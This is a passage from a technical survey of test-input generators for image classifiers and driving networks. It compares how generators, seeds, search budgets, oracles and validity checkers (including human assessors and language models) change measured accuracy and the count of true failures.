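The repair raised the score from about 89 to 99.9 percent without changing the network, but it also narrowed the test. The requirement still applies when a car is 20 metres ahead, but the new generator no longer learns from such scenes, so the suite provides little evidence of how the network handles them.

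The requirement about red lights had the opposite problem. It stated that the network must decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. Many tests failed, and the sampled images did show a red light, but it was so far down the road that a driver would not necessarily slow down yet. These failures count as true because the images meet the precondition, but the requirement may be too broad. The researchers suggest adding a limit such as "within 25 meters".

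In both cases, someone had to look at the images to find out what had gone wrong. The written requirement made this easier because the viewer could compare each image with a specific sentence. However, nobody examined the passing tests this way. If a passing image does not meet the precondition, the pass is not evidence that the network satisfies the requirement.

### Features nobody wrote down

When a network fails on very thick 7s, developers can collect more of them or ask whether the network will ever encounter them. A failure found by moving through a latent space comes with no such description. But RBT4DNN tests only the kinds of input that someone has thought to describe. The digit terms cover features such as thickness, slant and height, so a network that misreads 7s with a bar through the stem could pass all six requirements. The method also needs real examples for fine-tuning, so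 it is of little use for conditions missing from the training data.

Even within a requirement, the generator sets every detail the text leaves out. The rule about following distance does not mention the colour of the car ahead, so the pass rate is an average over whatever colours the generator produces. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied such features, using the same driving network, requirements and generators.

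For each requirement, the program starts with 100 images that meet the precondition and on which the network behaves correctly. An image-editing model changes one feature, such as the vehicle in front, and makes ten versions of each image. A second model compares the failing versions with their originals and describes what changed. The program groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones separately in the next round. The tester supplies an initial list of features and can let the second model add to it.

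When only the colour of the car in front changed to green, the network wrongly accelerated in 39.7 percent of the tests. The failure rate was 11.3 percent for blue vehicles and 10.5 percent for trucks. The program also found that teal caused failures, although teal was not on the tester's list of colours.

The second round of tests is needed because a feature can be common among the failures without causing many of them. At one stage, variants of "blue" described 69 percent of the failing pairs, far more than the later failure rate for blue cars would suggest. The editing model may have used blue often.

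Changing the whole background had much larger effects. The pass rate fell to 36.3 percent for the green-light requirement, and to 9.7 and 14.4 percent for the two requirements not to steer left. In the RBT4DNN tests, the network had passed at least 99.7 percent for each of those two requirements. Mozumder and colleagues checked samples of the edited green-light images and concluded that the images still met the precondition, so they attribute the failures to the network.

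The other four driving requirements had no failures when the background changed. Two of them forbid steering right, one forbids accelerating and one requires slowing down. A network that slowed down and steered slightly left whenever the background was unfamiliar would produce the same pattern. If that happened, the perfect scores on those four requirements do not show that the network understood the scene, and the low scores on the other three may all have one cause. The oracle also checks only the direction of steering, so it counts an angle barely left of centre the same as a sharp turn.

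SeFaR still relies on the tester to decide which features should not matter. For example, changing a sedan into a truck should not affect a rule about following distance. But if a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, turning the bus into a sedan removes the condition the test depends on.

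## How the generator changes the accuracy measured for one model

Running several generators against the same network shows how much the network's score on a test suite depends on the generator. Mzoughi and colleagues did this with a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. They took 1,000 test digits that the network classified correctly, split them into ten sets of 100, and gave each set to DeepFault, DeepHunter, SINVAD and AdvGAN, all with default settings. They averaged DeepHunter's results over its six coverage measures and DeepFault's over its three scoring formulas.

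The network got 1.0 percent of DeepFault's images wrong, 38.2 percent of DeepHunter's, 89.0 percent of SINVAD's and 99.1 percent of AdvGAN's. Subtracting these failure rates from 100 gives the suite accuracies in the first column of the table. The other columns show the same calculation for two larger networks trained on photographs.

| Generator | LeNet-5, MNIST | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | EfficientNetB3, ImageNet |
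|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 99.0% | 10.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepHunter | 61.8% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| SINVAD | 11.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| AdvGAN | 0.9% | 16.2% | 68.0% |

LeNet-5 appears as accurate on DeepFault's images as on ordinary digits, but its accuracy on AdvGAN's images is very low. The generators' order of difficulty also changes with the data set. DeepFault's images are the easiest for LeNet-5 and the hardest for the CIFAR-10 network, while DeepHunter's are the second easiest for LeNet-5 and the easiest for the CIFAR-10 network.

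SINVAD's zero on ImageNet is not evidence about the network, because Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its VAE to images of 300 by 300 pixels. The VAE produced invalid images, some entirely black.

### Three searches in latent space

The generators in that comparison work in very different ways, but similar generators can also give different results. Duan and colleagues compared LATTE, SINVAD and Mimicry, which all search a latent space. They gave each the same 100 correctly classified seeds and counted the generated images that changed the network's prediction. The table shows averages over ten runs.

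| Network | Validation accuracy | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 99.04% | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.67% | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.43% | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 88.31% | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 74.22% | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.19% | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

The percentages these counts represent depend on whether each run had 10,000 images in all or 10,000 per seed, which would make a million. A second experiment, with two networks, suggests that the total was 10,000. LATTE started from images on which LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 agreed, so the two networks could disagree on a generated image only if at least one of them had changed its answer. They disagreed on 27.6 percent of the generated images. If the 2,982 and 2,875 changes had each come from a million images,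 each network would have changed its answer about 0.3 percent of the time, and the two could have disagreed on at most about 0.6 percent of images.

The two experiments used different seeds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The counts are almost certainly out of 10,000, either because that was the total or because they are averages per seed. If so, LeNet-4's suite accuracy is 96.8 percent with SINVAD, 75.5 percent with Mimicry and 70.2 percent with LATTE.

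The choice of generator affects which network ranks higher much less than it affects the measured failure rate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all three generators found more failures in the network with the slightly higher validation accuracy. On ImageNet, SINVAD and Mimicry found fewer failures in ResNet50, while LATTE found fewer in VGG19. However, LATTE's difference of 147 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 210 between runs. A suite score can therefore be a poor guide to how often a network fails and still help to rank networks tested with the same procedure.

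The second experiment also covered Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothes, and SVHN, a data set of photographs of house numbers. For each data set, every generator made 10,000 images, and Duan and colleagues counted the images on which a pair of networks disagreed.

| Data set | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
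| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The two SVHN networks have validation accuracies of about 96 percent. They agreed on 93 percent of SINVAD's images and only 50 percent of LATTE's.

### Where the differences come from

#### The seeds

These comparisons all start from images that the network gets right. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) explains that an image the network already gets wrong is a known failure, so there is no need to alter it. This is sensible for finding new failures, but it means every network starts at 100 percent accuracy, however weak it is.

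Suppose a tester used all the held-out images as seeds and made the same number of new images from each. Write *A* for the validation accuracy, *s* for the suite accuracy with correctly classified seeds, and *t* for the share of correct answers on images made from the other seeds. The suite accuracy would be

$$A_{\text{all}} = A\,s + (1-A)\,t$$

If *t* is zero, LeNet-4's score with LATTE drops only slightly, from 70.2 to 69.5 percent. VGG19's score drops from 38.6 to 28.7 percent, because the restriction had removed a quarter of the held-out images. The restriction therefore raises the scores of weak networks most.

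The source of the seeds may also affect the measured accuracy. Mzoughi and colleagues took theirs from the test images. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) used training images, which a network may classify more confidently because it was trained on them.

#### Seeds or images

DeepHunter's failure rates were 71.4 percent per seed and 38.2 percent per input for the digit network, and 72.0 and 6.0 percent for the CIFAR-10 network. The two networks look about equally fragile by the per-seed rate, but the digit network's per-input rate is more than six times as high.

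The failure rate per input and the failure rate per seed are equal when a generator makes exactly one image per seed, as DeepFault and AdvGAN do. When a generator makes several images per seed, and the same number for every seed, the rate per input cannot be higher than the rate per seed, because it is the average of the seeds' own failure rates, which are zero for seeds without failures and at most one for the others.

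SINVAD's results for CIFAR-10 exceed this limit, with 80.2 percent of images failing but only 52.3 percent of seeds. It must have produced more images for some seeds than for others. It may, for example, have returned one image for about 65 of every 100 seeds and none for the rest, since 80.2 percent of 65 is about 52.

A low rate per seed can also mean that the generator hardly tried most seeds. Vekariya and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which image to alter next. They used four networks, including a LeNet-5 with 98.98 percent validation accuracy, and kept the types of alteration and the 15,000-round limit the same.

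The rule from an older program, TensorFuzz, mostly picks recently altered images, and it found failures for 7.0 percent of the seeds on average. DeepHunter's rule makes an image less likely to be picked the more often it has been altered, and it found failures for 64.6 percent. Vekariya and colleagues' own rule, which by default lets the program return to the same seed about 100 times at most, reached 77.6 percent. They attribute TensorFuzz's low figure to seeds that its rule never picked, so the figure is not evidence that the networks are robust around those seeds.

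#### Budget and stopping rule

The rate per seed also rises with the number of tries. If each image made from a seed fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* images is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

At DeepHunter's rate of 6.0 percent per image on CIFAR-10, generating 21 images per seed would give a rate of about 72 percent per seed, and generating 100 would give 99.8 percent. A tester could therefore make the network look worse just by running the program longer.

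Real tries are not independent, because some seeds are much harder to turn into failures than others. Duan, Che and Yang altered each seed 10,000 times with their own program, BayesWarp, and with older programs. On MNIST, the programs found failures for only 21 to 49 percent of the seeds. BayesWarp found failures for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seed with the same number of alterations.

Runs limited to the same number of images may take very different amounts of time. In experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, 15,000 rounds on CIFAR-100, a data set of photographs in 100 classes, took about two hours with the fastest coverage measure and six and a half days with the slowest. If every run had stopped after two hours, the run with the slowest measure would have completed only about a seventy-fifth of its rounds.

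The stopping rule also affects which images enter the suite. If a search stops at the first failure, on its 60th image, a tester who counts all 60 images gets a failure rate of 1.7 percent, while one who counts only the failing image gets 100 percent.

Vekariya and colleagues saved only the misclassified images, about 163,000 of them for MNIST. LeNet-5 got 2.66 percent of these right. After retraining on some of them, it got 89.44 percent of the rest right. The gain shows that the network learned to handle this kind of image, but the first score was low because the program had selected the images to fool the original network. It had not searched for images that fool the retrained network, and doing so would give a fairer comparison.

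#### Size and type of change

On digits, DeepFault changed the pixels least and had by far the lowest failure rate, at 1 percent. Its average change, by the measure that Mzoughi and colleagues used, was 0.13, compared with 2.50 for DeepHunter, 3.83 for AdvGAN and 9.41 for SINVAD. These small changes are a simpler explanation for the low failure rate than the one Mzoughi and colleagues suggest, which is that DeepFault's focus on suspicious neurons does not suit such simple images. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault's average change was 7.85, about 60 times as large, and its failure rate was 90 percent. DeepFault had also caused many errors on digits in its original experiments.

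The default settings can change different data sets by different amounts, so part of the reversal in the first table may come from the settings rather than the methods.

The size of the changes only partly explains how often images fail, because a small change designed to cause an error can be more effective than a large random change in brightness. Of the three generators that worked on ImageNet, DeepHunter made the largest changes, with an average of 12.26, but only 2.3 percent of its images failed. AdvGAN's average change was 1.28, and 32 percent of its images failed.

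The ranking of generators by the size of their changes also depends on the measure. Mzoughi and colleagues used a second measure, LPIPS, which compares how a separate vision network represents the two images and is meant to reflect how similar they look to people. By LPIPS, AdvGAN's digits were the closest to their seeds, at 0.12, and DeepHunter's were the furthest, at 0.45, even though DeepHunter's changes were smaller than AdvGAN's when measured in pixels.

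Vekariya and colleagues allowed fog, rain and blur without limiting how much the pixels could change, because a limit suited to faint noise would exclude many ordinary changes in weather or lighting. Their failure counts therefore measure robustness to different kinds of changes than counts from a generator with a strict pixel limit.

#### Access to the model

The same method can perform very differently depending on its access to the network. AdvGAN, for example, did much better when it could keep querying the classifier during training than when it worked from a fixed copy.

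Across different methods, however, more access to the network does not reliably reveal more failures. DeepFault has full access to the network's internals and found the fewest failures on MNIST. LATTE does not use the network while generating images, yet it found about nine times as many failures as SINVAD, which uses the network's outputs to guide its search. LATTE moves each seed towards another class, which was enough to change many of the network's predictions.

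#### The oracle

Vekariya and colleagues compare the network's prediction on a generated input with the seed's label. In their single-network test, Duan and colleagues compare it with the network's prediction on the seed. The two rules give the same count unless a tester includes misclassified seeds.

Counting disagreements between two networks gives a different number of failures than testing each network alone, even with correct seeds. LATTE's images changed LeNet-4's answer 2,982 times and LeNet-5's answer 2,875 times, or 5,857 times in all, but the networks disagreed on only 2,756 images in the two-network test. If the change rates were similar in both tests, many images must have changed both networks' answers. When both networks switch to the same new class, the two-network test doesn't count a failure. The networks may have made the same mistake, or the image may really have turned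 into another digit, and the test can't distinguish the two cases.

A disagreement between two networks also does not show which one is wrong, so the share of images on which they agree is not a suite accuracy for either.

### SINVAD in two studies

Mzoughi et al. and Duan et al. both ran SINVAD against a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST, using sets of 100 correctly classified seeds. Their results give suite accuracies of 11 and 97 percent.

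| SINVAD's failure rate | Mzoughi and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, per seed | 89.0% | 29% |
| MNIST, per input | 89.0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with VGG16, per seed | 52.3% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 with VGG16, per input | 80.2% | 6.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the rates per seed are fairly close, but the rates per input differ by a factor of twelve, probably because the two studies counted different images. SINVAD's boundary search tries many images for each seed and keeps the best one. The rate per input would be higher if a study counted only the final images than if it counted every image the search tried. The identical MNIST rates in the first study are also consistent with counting one image per seed.

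Differences in how the studies counted failures cannot explain why SINVAD found a failure for 89 percent of the digit seeds in one study and 29 percent in the other. The studies may have used it to search for different things. Kang and colleagues designed SINVAD so that the tester can change the goal, and they used it, for example, to look for images on which two networks disagree. Mzoughi and colleagues describe a version that tries to activate more neurons, whereas Duan and colleagues describe one that follows the boundary step by step. A search for new neuron activity is less likely to stay close to the seed, which would fit the large pixel changes in the first study.

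The running times also suggest that the two studies used very different set-ups. SINVAD took 57.6 seconds per digit in the first study and 11.4 seconds for 10,000 digits in the second. Part of the gap arises because only the first figure includes training the VAE.

The generative model can also differ. Kang and colleagues built VAEs for MNIST and SVHN, so running SINVAD on other data requires a new one. On ImageNet, Mzoughi and colleagues got black images and a failure rate of 100 percent. Duan and colleagues tested different networks with smaller images and got failure rates of 8 to 9 percent per input.

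Finally, each research group trains its own copy of LeNet-5. Duan and colleagues' copy had a validation accuracy of 98.67 percent, and the one in the BayesWarp experiments 98.12 percent. Mzoughi and colleagues say only that their networks had competitive accuracy. Le and Cao varied only the random seed and found that copies with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much change they tolerate.

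The published results do not show how much each of these causes contributes. Measuring that would require running SINVAD again and changing one cause at a time.

### Changing one setting

Merabishvili and colleagues changed a single setting within one generator. They used Mimicry, whose StyleGAN has a control called truncation that pulls each latent code *w* towards the average code *w̄*:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w-\bar{w})$$

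Setting ψ to 1 leaves the code unchanged, and lower values give more typical and less varied images. At each setting, the program mixed in features of another class until the classifier's prediction changed, and stopped after collecting 25 such images. Two people then judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class.

For the same digit classifier, the reported fault rate was 2.18 percent without truncation, 4.39 percent with ψ at 0.6, and 9.31 percent with an adaptive rule that lowers ψ for each seed only as far as necessary.

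These percentages are not the share of tests that the classifier failed. All 25 images at each setting were misclassified, because the program collected only those. The reported rates match the number of images that people accepted, *v*, divided by the number of seeds the program used, *n*:

$$\frac{v}{n} = \frac{25}{n} \times \frac{v}{25}$$

The rate of accepted images per seed depends on how many predictions changed per seed and what share of those images people accepted. Without truncation, the program needed 504 seeds and people accepted 11 images. With ψ at 0.6, it needed 455 seeds and people accepted 20, so the rate doubled mainly because the images were better. With the adaptive rule, it needed only 161 seeds and people accepted 15, so most of the increase came from using fewer seeds.

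The adaptive rule achieves this partly by keeping seeds that would fail the initial quality check without truncation, and these tend to lie close to a class boundary. A higher fault rate therefore does not mean that the classifier does worse on a fixed set of digits. With so few human judgements, the difference between 11 and 15 accepted images out of 25 could also easily be due to chance.

The best setting depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive rule gave a rate of 5.09 percent, close to the 4.72 percent without truncation, while a fixed ψ of 0.5 gave 13.5 percent. On digits, the same fixed value gave only 3.79 percent.

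### What makes two scores comparable

Two suite accuracies for different networks are directly comparable if both networks classified the same images and the same oracle judged their classifications. The report then has to identify the images and how they were chosen, because a suite built from one network's failures will favour the other network. If the generator makes new images for each network, the comparison is between the results of two searches. In that case, the report needs to give the generator's version, search goal and settings, any generative model it uses, its access to the network being tested, and the limits on how far an image may change.

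It should also state where the seeds came from, how many there were, and how many the network had already got wrong. For the budget, it should give the number of images tried per seed, the stopping rule, and which images were included in the final count. The LATTE results would have been much easier to interpret if they had included the numbers of failures, images and seeds as well as the percentages.

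The number of seeds also affects the margin of error, because images made from the same seed tend to pass or fail together. The number of LeNet-4 failures had a standard deviation of 124 between runs, compared with about 46 if LATTE's 10,000 digits had been independent. Assuming each run had 10,000 images in total, the 95 percent margin of error for a single run is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for independent images. Making more images from the same 100 seeds would do little to reduce this margin.

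Some comparisons cannot meet all these conditions. Duan, Che and Yang note that several older programs depend on rules written for particular networks, and that adapting those rules could change how the programs behave. They used the same seeds, budget and oracle wherever they could run a program reliably. Where they could not, they ran the program on the data and networks from its original paper and labelled the result a reference comparison.

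## Which of the reported failures are real

A misclassified image is a true failure only if people recognise it as part of the task and give it the same label as the seed.

The share of images that pass depends partly on how strictly a study defines validity. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. It need not look real, so a digitally altered picture of a dog can be valid as long as it clearly shows a dog. Weissl and colleagues, who developed HyNeA, are stricter and say that a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if people can identify the object in it.

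Suppose a generator reports failures for *f* of *n* seeds. If people judge a share *v* of the failing images to be valid, and a share *p* of the valid ones kept their label, the share of seeds with a true failure is

$$T = \frac{f}{n} \times v \times p$$

Moderate losses at each check compound because the shares multiply. If 70 percent of the images are valid and 60 percent of those keep their label, only 42 percent of the reported failures are real.

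### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran the first large study that checked several kinds of generator in this way. They collected 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers from each of five generators, plus 20 misclassified photographs from each of the four that could handle photographs. The seed images all showed the digit 5, except for the photographs, where they showed a pizza.

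The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two people looked at each image and chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". The researchers left out images when the two disagreed about whether an image was valid. This was rare for handwritten digits but happened for about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. The table covers the remaining images, and its "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that people still saw as a 5.

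| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

SINVAD's digits all looked like digits, but many no longer looked like a 5. The assessors agreed on 96 of its 100 images, and at most about 56 were confirmed as true failures. For house numbers, at most about 6 in 100 were. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly on the harder tasks because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range observed in training.

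The programs that edit pixels had a different problem. DeepXplore's lighting rule made some digits almost completely white or black, so people could not recognise them, but the digits that stayed readable were usually still 5s.

The result for DLFuzz on house numbers is harder to explain. DLFuzz makes small changes, yet people saw a different digit in half of the valid images. House-number photographs are small and blurred, and often show parts of neighbouring digits, so people might misread some of the originals too. Having people label the originals would show how much of the disagreement comes from DLFuzz's changes.

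For photographs, the assessors agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 images. They judged six of those ten valid, and five of the six still showed a pizza. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations were valid and kept their label.

These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few photographs. Even for SINVAD's digits, the 58 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study also provides little evidence about other classes. A small change can turn a 5 into a 6 or a 3, but other digits may be harder to change. Because every image in the study was a failure, the results show what share of the failures were real but not how often the classifier fails.

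### From reported to true failures

Maryam and colleagues do report how many seeds they started with. Their genetic search returned at most one misclassified image per seed, and 364 people checked the images in the same way, with two people checking each image.

A table caption in their paper labels the digit classifier's 99.46 percent as training accuracy, and the paper they cite for the network, by Kang and colleagues, gives no accuracy for it. Other evidence suggests that the caption may be wrong. The same table lists 75.00 percent for a pretrained VGG19 on ImageNet, close to the 74.22 percent that Duan and colleagues report for a VGG19 on held-out images. The digit classifier also correctly classified 99 of the 100 starting images that the VAE had rebuilt from held-out digits. Its validation accuracy is therefore probably high, but it may not be exactly 99.46 percent.

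The next table follows the digits from usable seeds to true failures. The larger initial step is ten times the smaller one.

| Model and initial step | Usable seeds | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with label kept | True failures per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, small | 99 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| GAN, small | 99 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion, small | 87 | 44 | 20 | 6 | 7% |
| VAE, large | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
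| GAN, large | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion, large | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |

With small steps, the search reported failures for 4 percent of the seeds with the VAE, 8 percent with the GAN and 51 percent with Stable Diffusion. The reported rate for Stable Diffusion was more than twelve times the rate for the VAE, but after the human checks it was about three and a half times.

With large steps, the ranking changes. The VAE and Stable Diffusion produced reported failures for every seed and the GAN for 97 percent of seeds, but the GAN produced the most true failures. Its lead over the VAE, 42 seeds to 36, could easily be due to chance, but both lead Stable Diffusion by too much for chance to explain.

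Stable Diffusion's trouble may come partly from the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its text prompt. Maryam and colleagues used a value of 3.5 to make the seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say that lower values loosen the connection to the prompt, which specifies the digit to draw. Changing the scale may also have altered the images even when the code barely moved, which would help explain the many failures reported with small steps.

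#### Why the true counts are lower bounds

The counts of true failures include only images that both assessors judged valid. This excludes 26 of the VAE's 99 images, and the published table does not separate those that both assessors rejected from those on which they disagreed. Some of the disputed images might have passed with more assessors. The search also stopped at the first misclassified image for each seed. If that image had turned into another digit, the seed added nothing to the count, even if there was a true failure nearby.

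Two people can agree by chance, or agree on a label that most others would reject. The counts are therefore lower bounds only if agreement between two assessors is enough to establish what an image shows.

The search found a confirmed error near at least 36 of the VAE's 99 seeds, even though the classifier was right on almost all the starting images. This is a failure rate per seed, not an error rate on digits in general.

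#### Harder images

Maryam and colleagues ran the same experiment on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and two classes from ImageNet. With the large step, the reported failure rate was at least 97 percent for every model and task, but the share of usable seeds with a confirmed true failure varied much more.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
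| Teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The reported failure rates are almost the same for a generator with true failures for 4 percent of its seeds and one with true failures for 86 percent. Stable Diffusion was the weakest model for handwritten digits and house numbers and the strongest for CIFAR-10 and pizzas. The VAE's 64 percent for teddy bears comes from only 14 usable seeds.

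The paper's text says that Stable Diffusion preserved the labels of 32 times as many CIFAR-10 images as the GAN did. Its table lists 37 images for Stable Diffusion and 5 for the GAN, which is 32 more, or about seven times as many.

### Programs that judge validity

Checking images by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs called validators to do it. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes one that later papers call DAIV. It uses a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so reconstruction quality can serve as a validity score.

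The validator then needs a threshold. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues scored the MNIST test images and a set of clothing pictures of the same size, and tried a range of thresholds. They kept the one with the highest F-measure:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If digits are the target, *P* is the share of accepted images that are digits, and *R* is the share of digits that the program accepts. The best threshold reached an F-measure of 0.99, so it separated digits from clothes almost perfectly. But generated tests rarely look like clothes. They are usually digits with some noise, a patch or a bent stroke, and the threshold was not chosen with such images in mind.

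SelfOracle, which other researchers developed for self-driving cars, needs no clothing pictures. It also uses a VAE, but fits a curve called a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate α, and the program sets the threshold τ so that

$$\Pr(\text{error} > \tau) = \alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set α, the share of ordinary images the program would reject, to 0.01 percent, or about one in 10,000. This setting does not control how many invalid images the program accepts.

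#### Where validators and people disagree

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with their human assessors and report an overall agreement of 78 percent, which they call a good match. But on both digits and house numbers, a program that accepted every input would have agreed with the assessors more often than DAIV or SelfOracle did. People judged 459 of the 478 undisputed digits to be valid, so accepting all of them would have scored 96 percent, compared with 67 percent for DAIV and 83 percent for SelfOracle. For house numbers, accepting everything would have scored 81 percent, compared with 70 percent for DAIV and 76 percent for SelfOracle.

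Neither DAIV nor SelfOracle rejected any of the 19 digits that people judged invalid. DAIV rejected 138 digits and SelfOracle rejected 60, all of which people had accepted.

Most of the wrongly rejected digits came from generators that edit pixels. People can still read a digit with a little noise on MNIST's black background, but the noise makes the image unlike anything the VAE has learned to reconstruct. DeepJanus turns house numbers into black-and-white outlines, and both programs also rejected all 46 of the outlines that people could still read.

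The VAEs made the opposite mistake on photographs and accepted everything. ImageNet is so varied that they had learned to reconstruct the lines, colours and textures of almost any picture, even ones in which people could not make out any object.

A validator also does not check whether an image still matches its original label. For house numbers, both validators accepted all 74 of the SINVAD images on which the human assessors agreed. The assessors accepted 67 of them, but at most about six of those still showed a 5, the original label.

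#### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues examined whether invalid images distort neuron coverage, which several generators try to raise. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, on eight networks. Their validator rejected 42 percent of the generated images on average, including all of those from DeepConcolic.

In one example, 100 accepted images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit-recognition network, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 rejected images raised the count to 42 neurons and the coverage to 0.808. Across the networks, generators and four coverage measures, rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as accepted ones in 72 percent of comparisons.

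Ordinary software often has separate code for handling bad input, so tests with bad input run only that code. A neural network has no separate part for bad input. An unreadable image can activate the same neurons as a readable one, or additional ones, so the coverage score can't be used to distinguish them. A generator designed to increase coverage may therefore produce more and more invalid images.

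But "invalid" here means the validator rejected the image. In the later comparison with people, DAIV rejected 65 of DeepXplore's digits and 59 of DLFuzz's, all of which people had judged valid. The experiment therefore clearly shows that unusual images raise coverage, but is weaker evidence that unreadable ones do.

Dola and colleagues found that the result depends on the validator. They repeated the test with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is. It rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, while the VAE had rejected 36 to 46 percent for three of the tested networks and less than 1 percent for the fourth.

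The validator can also be built into DeepXplore by adding the VAE's score to the quantity that the search maximises. This version produced 5.6 times as many digits that the validator accepted as the original did. A search like this avoids whatever its validator rejects, so it may miss noisy digits that people can read but the classifier gets wrong.

#### Learning from human judgements

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), trained a validator directly on human judgements. They used Riccio and Tonella's images, but replaced the original 80 photographs with 480 newly generated ones. They then took VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with one that classifies images as valid or invalid, and trained only the new part. The network learns the boundary between valid and invalid from the human judgements, so nobody has to choose a threshold on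 a reconstruction score.

The validator was tested on the 30 percent of images held back. The table compares how well it and five other validators agree with people. DeepSVDD draws a sphere around the training images in a network's feature space and rejects any image that falls outside it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each received the image and a written definition of validity.

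| Validator | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal did best on all three tasks, but its scores are high partly because valid images are common. Accepting every image as valid would score about 96 percent on digits and 81 percent on house numbers, so DeepNaqqal's gains over that baseline are about two and five percentage points. The digit result also depends on very few cases, since a test set this size contains only about six invalid digits.

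A tester with a new generator would have no human judgements of its images, so the researchers simulated this by training DeepNaqqal on all but one generator and testing it on the one left out. Averaged over the generators, it agreed with people on 96.0 percent of the digits and 81.9 percent of the house numbers. Accepting every image would have given about 96 and 81 percent agreement.

The averages hide cases where DeepNaqqal was useful. On DeepJanus's house-number images, many of which people could not read, it agreed with people 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for accepting every image. On SINVAD's house-number images, it agreed with people 83 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for accepting every image, because it rejected images that people could read.

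The language models had trouble with images that people found easy. People judged all 99 undisputed DLFuzz digits to be valid, but GPT-5.1 agreed on only 26 percent of them.

#### Other automatic checks

Some programs check for the seed's object instead of general validity. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses an object detector for this and compares it with seven people on 699 images. The detector and the people agreed on 521 images, or about 75 percent. The detector rejected 99 images that did contain the object and passed 79 that did not. The participants could also answer that an image showed both the original object and the one the classifier had named, which a study that allows only one answer cannot record.

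Many studies use simpler measures. Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage methods lists the average distance between original and generated images, and scores for how natural a collection of images looks. Such a score can miss whether people can still recognize what an image shows. In an example from *TestifAI* (2026), two altered versions of a picture come from settings with equal quality scores, but people can identify the object in only one of them.

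Similarity to an earlier image can also be a misleading sign that an image is valid. Merabishvili and colleagues kept a misclassified image only if it was very similar to the generated image it came from. Without truncation, people still rejected more than half of the digits that passed this check. A close match is little help if the starting image was already hard to read, and in one of their examples the starting image was invalid.

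### When an uncertain label still leaves useful evidence

Discarding every image that fails a check can lose information about the classifier. Two images that look the same to people should get the same answer, even if nobody can say which answer is correct. For example, if a mail-sorting machine reads a sloppy digit as a 5 on one scan and as a 6 on the next, it could send two identical letters to different towns.

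Weissl and colleagues, who developed Mimicry, and Kang and colleagues both look for images near class boundaries. Weissl's group considers these boundaries crucial for understanding how reliable a classifier is on unfamiliar inputs. Kang's group argues that ambiguous images can help show whether a boundary is where people would expect it.

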